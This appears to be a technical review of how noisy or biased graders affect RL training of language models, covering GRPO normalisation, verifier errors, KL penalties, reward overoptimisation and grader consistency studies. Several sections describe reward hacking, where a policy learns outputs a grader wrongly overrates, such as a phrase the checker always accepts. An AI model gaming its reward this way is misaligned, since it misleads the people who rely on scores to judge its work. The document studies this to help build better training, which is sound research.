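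When $J$ is positive, noise slows the fall of $p$, but the policy still ends up with every answer right, which they describe as "rate, not fate". They roughly estimate that training with a grader whose $J$ is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

This makes the weak reading of the claim precise for pass/fail grading. A positive $J$ means that right outputs score higher on average, and detecting the difference takes extra samples or steps. A grader can contradict itself often and still satisfy both conditions if the budget is large enough.

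### Noise in groups of equally good outputs

The equation describes the average movement of the policy but not the random movement around it, which group normalisation can make large.

Suppose eight drafts all deserve a 70, and a model judge gives them 71, 69, 70, 72, 68, 70, 71 and 69. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the draft with 72 gets an advantage of +1.63 and the one with 68 gets −1.63. Now suppose another eight drafts differ greatly in quality and correctly receive 80, 60, 70, 90, 50, 70, 80 and 60. Their advantages are exactly the same. Making the judge's errors a hundred times smaller would not help the first group, because dividing by the standard deviation would scale them back up.

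*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains this by splitting the variance of a group's rewards into the variance of true quality and the variance of the noise. The share due to quality is the reliability of the scores within the group. If a judge's scores scatter by 1.7 points, reliability is 0.58 when the standard deviation of the drafts' quality is 2 points, but only 0.014 when it is 0.2 points. The advantages are equally large in both cases. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, in which the minimum error of a normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

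Noise can also reverse the sign of an advantage. The formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) implies that a draft whose quality is one standard deviation above its group's mean gets a negative advantage about 10% of the time when the standard deviation is 2 points for quality and 1.7 for noise. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 points instead, this happens 38% of the time. Most drafts are closer to the mean, so their advantages have the wrong sign more often.

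If the drafts in a group are equally good and the grading errors are independent, the resulting updates point in random directions and tend to cancel over many steps. Until they cancel, they move the policy as much as informative updates do, so training needs smaller steps or larger batches to limit that movement.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, leaves out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a learned reward model and found that leaving out the division raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 57.0% to 61.2%. The change made little difference on mathematics problems with deterministic pass/fail rewards. This fits the explanation, but leaving out the division also changes how much weight each prompt gets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

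Dropping the division does not remove the noise either. If noise scatters scores by 1.7 points, the scores of equally good drafts would still spread about two thirds as widely as those of a group whose quality varies by 2 points. Dropping the division helps more when quality differences within the informative groups are much larger than the noise.

Repeatable errors do more harm than random ones. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, describes reward models that give nearly identical scores to similar images. Dividing by the standard deviation of those scores magnifies the tiny differences between them. The paper calls this effect "illusory advantage" and argues that it causes reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing better work. Purely random differences could not push a policy steadily in one direction, so some of the magnified differences must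 recur for hacking to develop.

Pass/fail grading limits the magnification but does not remove the noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with groups of eight, the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. If the reward is instead the share of 40 responders who named an item, an item named by one responder can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, and one of its models trained without trouble on such rewards once the researchers controlled output length.

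Suppose all eight outputs are correct and the grader accepts each with probability 0.9. A perfect grader would produce no update, but this one makes at least one error in 57% of such groups. Usually it rejects a single output, which gives that correct output an advantage of −2.65 and produces an update two thirds as large as the maximum. If all eight outputs are wrong and the grader accepts each with probability 0.3, 94% of groups produce an update.

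Groups whose outputs are all right or all wrong become more common as a policy improves. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of groups with identical rewards rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Those groups gave no training signal, but with a noisier grader many of them would have produced updates based only on grading error.

### Testing the assumptions

The claim that noise affects only the rate of learning rests on several assumptions. One is that errors depend only on whether the output is right. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested for independence using 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight outputs carried about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect prompt difficulty, which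 Xin did not separate out.

Correlated errors can remove or reverse the training signal for a prompt, and larger groups fix neither problem. If a checker can't parse the correct form of an answer, it may reject the whole group, and the algorithm learns nothing from that prompt. If the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects right outputs and accepts wrong ones that match the key, so $J$ is negative for that prompt even if it is high on average across prompts.

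Errors that depend on a feature of the output are more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce the feature. Suppose the grader in the running example always accepts wrong outputs that contain a certain phrase, and 1% of wrong outputs contain it. An audit before training would find a $J$ of 0.59. But wrong outputs with the phrase always earn 1, while right outputs earn 0.9 on average. If the phrase turns up often enough for training to reinforce it, it can spread to nearly all wrong outputs, which would lower $J$ to about −0.1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

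Rad and colleagues' equation allows $J$ to change during training, in which case a positive starting $J$ no longer guarantees success. Gupta and Joshi report on one verifier that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger one's. If it accepted 90% of correct outputs from both generators, its $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

Results from real test suites partly support the theory. When $J$ is positive, wrong outputs that the grader accepts should gradually disappear. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used unit tests with naturally occurring gaps and found that the share of these outputs shrank in only one of three model families. It did not grow in the other two, and a run twice as long did not change the flat trend.

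Unlimited training is another assumption, and it matters most near the end. For the running example, the equation gives these step counts relative to a perfect grader:

| Improvement in the share of right outputs | Steps needed, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 90% | 1.9 times |
| From 90% to 99% | 3.5 times |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 10 times |

Once 99% of outputs are right, only about 7% of those the grader rejects are wrong, so the remaining mistakes hardly stand out among the rejections. In general, the share of wrong outputs, $p$, eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the grader never rejects a right output, but only to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps will therefore end with lower accuracy under noise, even if it would eventually reach the same accuracy.

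*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a KL penalty of fixed strength, the policy settles at a strictly lower accuracy when the rewards are noisy, because noise weakens the push from the reward while the penalty's pull towards the starting model stays the same. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance point when they add the penalty to their equation, so the two papers disagree less than their headline claims suggest. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also proposes a correction for known error rates.

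How much accuracy the policy loses depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. For a prompt that the starting model answers correctly half the time, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives these final accuracies:

| $\beta$ | Perfect grader | Accepts 90% of right, 30% of wrong ($J$ = 0.6) | Accepts 50% of right, 40% of wrong ($J$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 81% | 55% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 98% | 60% |
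| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 88% |

The loss is small enough to ignore when the penalty is weak and the grader is fairly good, but it rises to 12 points with a poor grader and the same penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set its penalty coefficient to 0.04, but its objective averages over the tokens of each output, so that value can't be compared directly with the $\beta$ in the table.

Clipping matters less in theory. Rad and colleagues show that, if the steps are small, it leaves the average direction of training unchanged to a first approximation. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping stabilised updates but did not correct the bias from grading errors.

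The policy must sometimes produce a right answer. If $p$ is exactly 1, the equation predicts no change in the policy, because training has no right output to reinforce. Very hard prompts come close to this case. If one output in 1,000 is right, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a right one. A grader that accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones would trigger an update in about 94% of groups, but only about 3 in every 1,000 outputs it accepted would be right.

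## How strongly to optimise an unreliable measure, in theory

A designer who has to use an unreliable grader can still choose how strongly to optimise its scores, for instance by changing the KL penalty or stopping training early. Economists have analysed the similar question of how much of a worker's pay should depend on a noisy measure of performance.

### Pay for noisy performance

Suppose a worker chooses an effort level $e$, at a personal cost of $ce^2/2$. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, who sees only a measure of effort whose error has variance $\sigma^2$. The employer pays a fixed sum plus $k$ for each unit of measured effort, so $k$ is the strength of the incentive.

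*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives conditions under which a straight-line contract like this is the best possible. Workers can game more complicated contracts. For example, if a contract imposes a large fine below some threshold, a worker who can follow the running total needs to make a special effort only when the total nears that threshold.

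The worker dislikes risk and values uncertain pay at its average minus $r/2$ times its variance. The worker's best choice of effort is $k/c$, and the joint gain to worker and employer is

$$\frac{k}{c}-\frac{k^2}{2c}-\frac{rk^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The three terms are the value of the effort, its cost and the cost of the risk. The joint gain is largest when

$$k=\frac{1}{1+rc\sigma^2}$$

If $rc = 1$, the best incentive is 0.8 for a variance of 0.25, 0.5 for a variance of 1 and 0.2 for a variance of 4. A stronger incentive would produce more effort, but the added risk would outweigh the benefit. When $r$, $c$ and $\sigma^2$ are all 1, an incentive of 1 gives a joint gain of zero, no better than a fixed wage, while an incentive of 0.5 gives 0.25.

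Real contracts follow this pattern only loosely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper for that year's economics prize, reports that some studies of chief executives find stronger incentives where performance is easier to measure, while others find the opposite or no relationship. People who are more comfortable with risk may choose riskier jobs, which would hide the effect. A study of farm contracts in Renaissance Italy supported the theory after accounting for this.

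### Incentives for several tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a worker divides effort between tasks. The main example is a teacher whose pupils sit a test of basic skills. No test measures how well the teacher encourages independent thinking, though the teacher would put some effort into that without extra pay.

In a simple version of their model, both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit of effort, $c$ is 1, and each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes $s$ units away from independent thinking. The best incentive for test results is then

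$$k=\frac{1-s}{1+r\sigma^2(1-s^2)}$$

If $s$ is 0.5, the best incentive is 0.5 even when the test is perfectly accurate. If $r$ and the variance are both 1, the best incentive drops to 0.29, whereas it would be 0.5 for a worker with only one task. If $s$ is 1, the school should pay nothing for test results, however accurate they are. Poor measurement of one task can therefore justify weaker incentives on another that is easy to measure.

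Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is not. If a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner, the best contract is a fixed fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

### Where the analogy with training fails

If the agent's risk aversion, $r$, is zero, the formula for a single task gives an incentive of 1 whatever the variance. A policy in training has no risk aversion, because the usual algorithms maximise average reward and the policy has no income for the designer to insure.

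Random errors that average zero for every output don't change which policy is best under a given penalty, so they may be a reason for smaller steps or larger batches but not for a weaker objective. With pass/fail grading, where errors weaken the reward's effect relative to a fixed penalty, the designer would need to weaken the penalty to reach the same policy, which is the opposite of the economists' advice.

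A footnote to the 1991 paper gives a better reason for restraint. Holmstrom and Milgrom replace the random error with a bias that the worker can exploit. The worker can inflate the measure by $m$ units at a cost of $m^2/2\gamma$, and this inflation produces nothing of value. An incentive of $k$ then leads to $\gamma k$ units of inflation, and the best incentive is $1/(1+c\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ equals $r\sigma^2$, this is the same incentive as with random error.

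In training, inflation corresponds to the policy shifting towards outputs that the grader reliably overrates. More optimisation gives the policy more chances to find such outputs, including kinds that were too rare at the start for anyone to have checked how the grader scores them. If these outputs displace good work, as punctuality displaced care in the builder's case, optimising harder can make the policy worse.

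### Moving less where rewards are uncertain

Random errors can also become repeatable. Many training runs use a reward model, a network trained on examples of human preferences to predict which answer people would prefer. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same 50,000 or so labelled preference pairs. The ten gave noticeably different scores to one answer about who created Superman. These differences came from chance in training, but if a run uses only one of the ten models, the same error recurs every time the same output comes up.

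Their remedy, variance-aware policy optimisation, restrains the policy more where the reward estimate is less certain. In its simplest form, the designer limits the sum of squared changes in the outputs' probabilities, after multiplying each squared change by the variance of that output's reward estimate. As long as no probability reaches zero, the best change for output $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat R_i-\lambda}{\sigma_i^2}$$

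where $\hat R_i$ is its estimated reward, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that estimate and $\lambda$ is a common baseline that makes the changes add up to zero. An invented example with three outputs shows the difference:

| Output | Estimated reward | Variance | Change, ordinary limit | Change, variance-aware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | +1.33 | +0.21 |
| B | 3 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.89 |
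| C | 1 | 1 | −1.67 | −1.11 |

The changes are in relative units because their actual size depends on the limit. The ordinary method moves mostly towards A, whose high estimate may be due to luck. The variance-aware method moves four times as far towards B as towards A.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated a choice among three options, and their new method reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. For each of seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards, they also trained 80 policies with the new method and 80 with the comparison method. The new method made the variance of the policies' true rewards 2.5 to 9 times smaller, but the average true reward was statistically the same. The method therefore suits a designer who has one training run and wants to avoid a bad result, which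 reflects the designer's aversion to risk rather than the policy's.

If every output has the same variance, the method amounts to an ordinary penalty. The method also can't protect against errors that the reward models share, because their scores then agree and the low variance lets the policy move freely.

The language-model experiments used a KL penalty weighted by variance. Unlike an unweighted KL penalty, it is not smallest at the starting policy, so it has the side effect of moving the policy towards low-variance outputs even when all the rewards are equal.

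### Light and heavy tails

An ordinary KL penalty treats all outputs alike, and whether it is enough depends partly on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write an output's reward as its true value plus an error. In their main theorems, an output has the same average reward each time the policy produces it, so the error is repeatable, a fixed function of the output.

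An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does in a power law. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If error and true value are both normally distributed and true value accounts for half the variance in rewards, the true gain at any KL distance is 71% of what a perfect grader would give, so this kind of error is no reason to stop optimising.

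Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the penalty. The KL distance is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Its unit is the nat, and picking the best of 100 outputs moves a policy about 3.6 nats. Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, for $t$ of 1 or more. Two small changes to the policy then have these effects:

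| Outputs made more likely | Old probability | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Error above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

With a normal error of the same standard deviation, raising the average reward by 15 would take a KL distance of 150 nats. In both rows, nearly all outputs are as likely as before and the favoured ones are no better than average, so true value hardly changes. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A run that learns from its own samples would rarely sample a one-in-a-billion output.

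The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a chat model scores that were roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL distance of 13 nats. Picking the best of a million ordinary responses produces about the same KL distance.

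A reward with an upper and a lower limit, such as a pass/fail verdict, can't be heavy-tailed, so capping the reward is one safeguard. But the cap can introduce an error of its own. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalised no more for an enormous loss than for one that just reached the lower limit.

Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on true value. In a counterexample from the same paper, true value has a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for outputs more than 1 unit from the average, while those within 1 unit have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value, yet raising the minimum accepted score from 1 to 2 and then 3 lowers the average true value of accepted outputs from 0.74 to 0.57 and then 0.34, because more of them are mediocre outputs with large errors. With an extremely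 high minimum, the average climbs back towards 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0), but it doesn't grow indefinitely as it would with errors independent of true value.

### True reward that rises and then falls

The standard experiment on this pattern is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and check smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ responses, and tracked the gold model's score for the resulting responses.

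The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the strength of a penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain from best-of-$n$ selection peaks at a KL distance of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. At 25 nats the gain is zero. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL distance at which it occurs. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gain peaked.

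Random label noise did not cause the fall in the gold score, because the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed error would have slowed the rise in the gold score without reversing it. They attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's inaccurate scores for responses unlike those it was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value were not independent, which is compatible with that explanation.

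In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More preference data raised the gold score, but the 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. A policy that moves a KL distance of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller of these limits applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as

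$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

The KL distance worth allowing therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Doubling the data justifies allowing only about 0.7 more nats. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When the labels were exact, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. When they added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, the rule still explained about 95%, although plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they found each peak using the gold score, which a team would not have in practice.

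*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the rise and fall "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. Newer results on judges that write their verdicts as text are less uniform. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges of several sizes and a larger reference judge as the gold model. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often on a fixed test but produced lower-rated policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. One such policy's rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 that another policy reached with an untrained judge of the same size.

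When they varied the strength of the restraint, however, the weakest setting gave the highest peak reference rating, 1,122, compared with 357 under the strongest. These runs lasted only 260 steps, so over-optimisation might have set in with longer training. Within that period, stronger restraint would have reduced the real gains, if the reference judge's ratings were accurate.

There is some reason to doubt that the reference was a reliable measure of story quality. In one run that it rated highly, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare stories from two of the matched settings, it chose those from the higher-rated policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with chance.

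## Measurements of how consistently people, models and programs grade

The theory so far takes the size of a grader's errors as given. To estimate it, researchers have graders score the same work again, compare graders with one another, or check scores against known answers. The published figures range from perfect repetition to little better than chance, partly because studies measure agreement in different ways.

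### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the identical-score rate, the share of items that get the same score every time. If a judge grades five essays twice and four get the same score both times, the rate is 80%.

This rate falls as the number of gradings rises. Suppose a paper gets a 6 in 90% of gradings and a 7 in the rest. Two gradings will match 82% of the time, but four will all match only 66% of the time and ten only 35%. The same judge will therefore look less consistent in a study with ten gradings per paper than in one with two.

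Cohen's kappa allows for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers twice, accepts 80 each time and gives the same verdict both times on 80 of the 100. Unrelated verdicts would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. If the judge had accepted 50 answers each time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.6. On scales with more than two grades, weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two grades are close.

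Kendall's W measures how well several rankings of the same items agree, from 0 to 1. Suppose three drafts are graded three times, and the rankings are A, B, C twice and B, A, C once. The drafts' ranks add up to 4, 5 and 9, and the squared distances of these totals from their mean of 6 add up to 14. Three identical rankings would give totals of 3, 6 and 9, and a sum of 18. W is the ratio of the two sums, 14/18, or 0.78. If the rankings were instead ABC, BCA and CAB, every total would be 6 and W would be 0.

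A high identical-score rate can be almost worthless, because a grader that gives every paper the same score is perfectly consistent but can't rank them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty models review 24 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rated 23 of the 24 papers a 2.

The same two models could tell papers apart better when they estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Guo checked this on papers from the previous year's conference, for which the acceptance decisions were known. With the 4-point ratings, one model rated a random accepted paper higher than a random rejected one 49% of the time and the other did so 51% of the time, counting ties as half. With percentiles, the figures were 66% and 72%.

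### Agreement with itself, with others and with the truth

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and Yorke ran the whole comparison three times in one day at temperature zero. In an earlier set of runs, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges. Guo made similar comparisons for reviews of conference papers:

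| Comparison | Yorke, weighted kappa | Guo, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, run again | 0.76 | 0.87 and 0.94 (two runs of one Claude Opus version) |
| Different judges | 0.44 to 0.55 | 0.73 (Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5) |
| Judge and people | not measured | 0.44 (Claude Opus 5.5 and the mean of two reviewers) |

The two columns use different statistics, so only the order within each column is informative. In both columns, a judge agrees most with itself. The gap between the first two rows comes from errors that a judge repeats but other judges don't share, and re-running one judge would never reveal them.

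Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers of conference papers and found that the AI reviewers' errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'.

### People

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its labellers agreed about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so this is a kappa of about 0.46.

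Experts don't necessarily do much better. For *PaperCritic* (2026), a paper on training AI reviewers, three experts rated 226 criticisms from reviews of seven ICLR submissions on soundness, relevance to the submission's claims and seriousness. Agreement among the experts was 0.597, and agreement between a model and the experts was 0.624. The model seems to have matched the experts about as well as they matched each other, though seven papers is a small sample.

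People agree far less about whole papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between the scores of two reviewers of the same ICLR 2026 paper, across 112,180 pairs. If reviewers are interchangeable, this correlation is the reliability of a single reviewer's score, so only 18% of the variance in scores comes from differences between papers that reviewers agree on. A year later, Guo found a rank correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the mean of the other two, across 36,464 submissions.

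This sets a low limit on how closely any grader can match human scores. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.18 and reviewers' errors are independent, the mean of two reviewers has a reliability of about 0.31. A grader that perfectly measured what reviewers' scores have in common would correlate with that mean at √0.31, or about 0.55. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.44, compared with this limit of 0.55, and a single human reviewer reached only 0.23 on the same papers.

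Committee decisions are only slightly more consistent. *APRES* (2026), a paper on a system that revises research papers, describes an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference in which two committees separately judged the same papers and disagreed on 23% of them. Rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. These two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. At that rate, unrelated decisions would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.35.

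All of these studies compare different people, so their figures combine each person's inconsistency with lasting differences in strictness and taste, such as one reviewer always marking a point low. As with model judges, these lasting differences count as random error only if the pipeline draws a new grader each time.

### Model judges that grade the same work again

In an October 2026 University of Auckland study, models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. The rates for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna were in the low thirties percent. For 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point.

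Matching ten times is a demanding test, since a judge that gave every paper its usual score in 94.5% of reviews would pass it for only 57% of papers. A one-point error hardly matters when papers differ by five points, but it matters a great deal when a system has to choose between drafts that differ by half a point. Voss is therefore too harsh, as a general rule, in treating even a shift from 6 to 7 between two readings as a basic failure in a reviewer.

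In other measurements, the consistency of AI reviewers varies with the model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the two most consistent reviewers gave different scores in two reviews of the same paper in only 5% to 6% of cases. But different models ranked the papers quite differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each of its models review each of ten papers ten times. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

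Smaller and older models can be much noisier. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times each from their abstracts. Its scores had a reliability of 0.42, so more than half of their variance was noise. The scores' position on the scale was also a problem. In a smaller test, averaging up to five ratings did not change that position, so the judge's kappa at its fixed cutoff stayed at about 0.05.

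Even elaborate grading can be inconsistent. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers. Another agent then graded each submission by checking its text, code and logs against a detailed rubric. When they graded 52 submissions four times each, all four overall grades matched for 86.5% of submissions with GPT-6-Astra as the grader and for 57.7% with Claude-Opus-5.5. Lee and colleagues caution that consistent grades are not necessarily correct.

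For group-relative training, what matters is whether a judge keeps outputs to the same prompt in the same order. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, generated eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 30-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen3 family then scored every answer sixteen times from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1. The median W was 0.61. With $m$ rankings, the average correlation between two of them is

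$$\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

which gives about 0.59 here. Two gradings of the same eight answers would therefore often put them in a noticeably different order.

The standard deviation of an answer's sixteen scores reached about 4.5. This is close to the maximum for a 1-to-10 scale, and is only possible if about half the scores are near 1 and half near 10. Patel and colleagues mention an answer that got a 2 in one grading and a 10 in another.

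Part of the instability probably came from the answers being similar. The judge's average scores depended more on the prompt than on which of the eight answers it was grading, and noise easily reverses small differences in quality.

Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. But a W of 0.61 evidently did not prevent learning when they trained a model on this judge's scores with ordinary GRPO. The trained model had a 57% win rate against its starting version, according to a different judge.

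### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Yorke's three identical runs produced overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a 100-point scale. Each comparison ended in a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie, and 21.2% of these outcomes changed between one run and another. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and the judge reversed the winner in only 2% of cases. The overall score hardly moved because similar numbers of outcomes shifted in each direction.

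Instability was concentrated in close comparisons. On a rerun, the outcome changed for 43.4% of the pairs the judge had rated as tied, but for only about 5% of those with the two largest margins. Yorke chose two models of similar overall strength, so close comparisons were common and the 21.2% is not necessarily typical. But training runs and improvement loops often make close comparisons too, because they compare drafts from one model or small revisions of one prompt.

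The effect of the noise depends on whether a system uses the individual verdicts or the overall score. Training uses the individual verdicts as the reward, so a fifth of these outcomes would change if the judge ran again. A loop that keeps a new version only if it scores better uses the overall score. Yorke's three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the loop graded each version once, it would need a measured gain of about 1.7 points to reach two standard errors, even if the models' answers never varied. These estimates are rough because they come from only three runs.

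A model's rank on a leaderboard can also change. When Yorke compared the results with published scores for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th with the same answers.

### When other rules change the verdict

A judge can check every rule in a long rubric in one call, which is cheaper than a separate call for each. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the verdicts. The researchers gave six model judges 500 conversations between users and AI systems, and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge checked the rules both one at a time and all together, with every call repeated five times.

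The rate of reported violations differed significantly between giving the judge one rule at a time and giving it all 57 together for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. Judges almost always reported fewer violations when given the full list. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but reported no violation when given all 57.

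When Liao and colleagues required judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others. This suggests that the judges had not simply lost track of their own findings, and that the longer list of rules had changed their verdicts on individual rules.

They also counted conversations in which a judge's verdict on the full list of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules. The share rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise could occur without any change in leniency. If each individual verdict had a 1% chance of being a false report of a violation, there would be at least one false report among 57 verdicts 44% of the time. The changes in violation rates for individual rules are better evidence of a change in leniency, since they compare many verdicts on the same rule.

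These conversations have no answer key, so the study can't show which method is more accurate. A designer may even want some rules to soften others. Either way, a pipeline that always presents the full list will get the same lenient verdicts however many times it repeats the call.

### Programs

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so its identical-score rate is 100%. It also repeats its errors, so finding them requires an independent check of the work.

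Gupta and Joshi bring together audits of this kind. Answer matchers, which compare a model's final answer with a key, err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were provably equal to the key. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of these answers. A team that tested either configuration only by rerunning it would find it perfectly consistent.

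Many of the causes are trivial. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. Another checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce this error.

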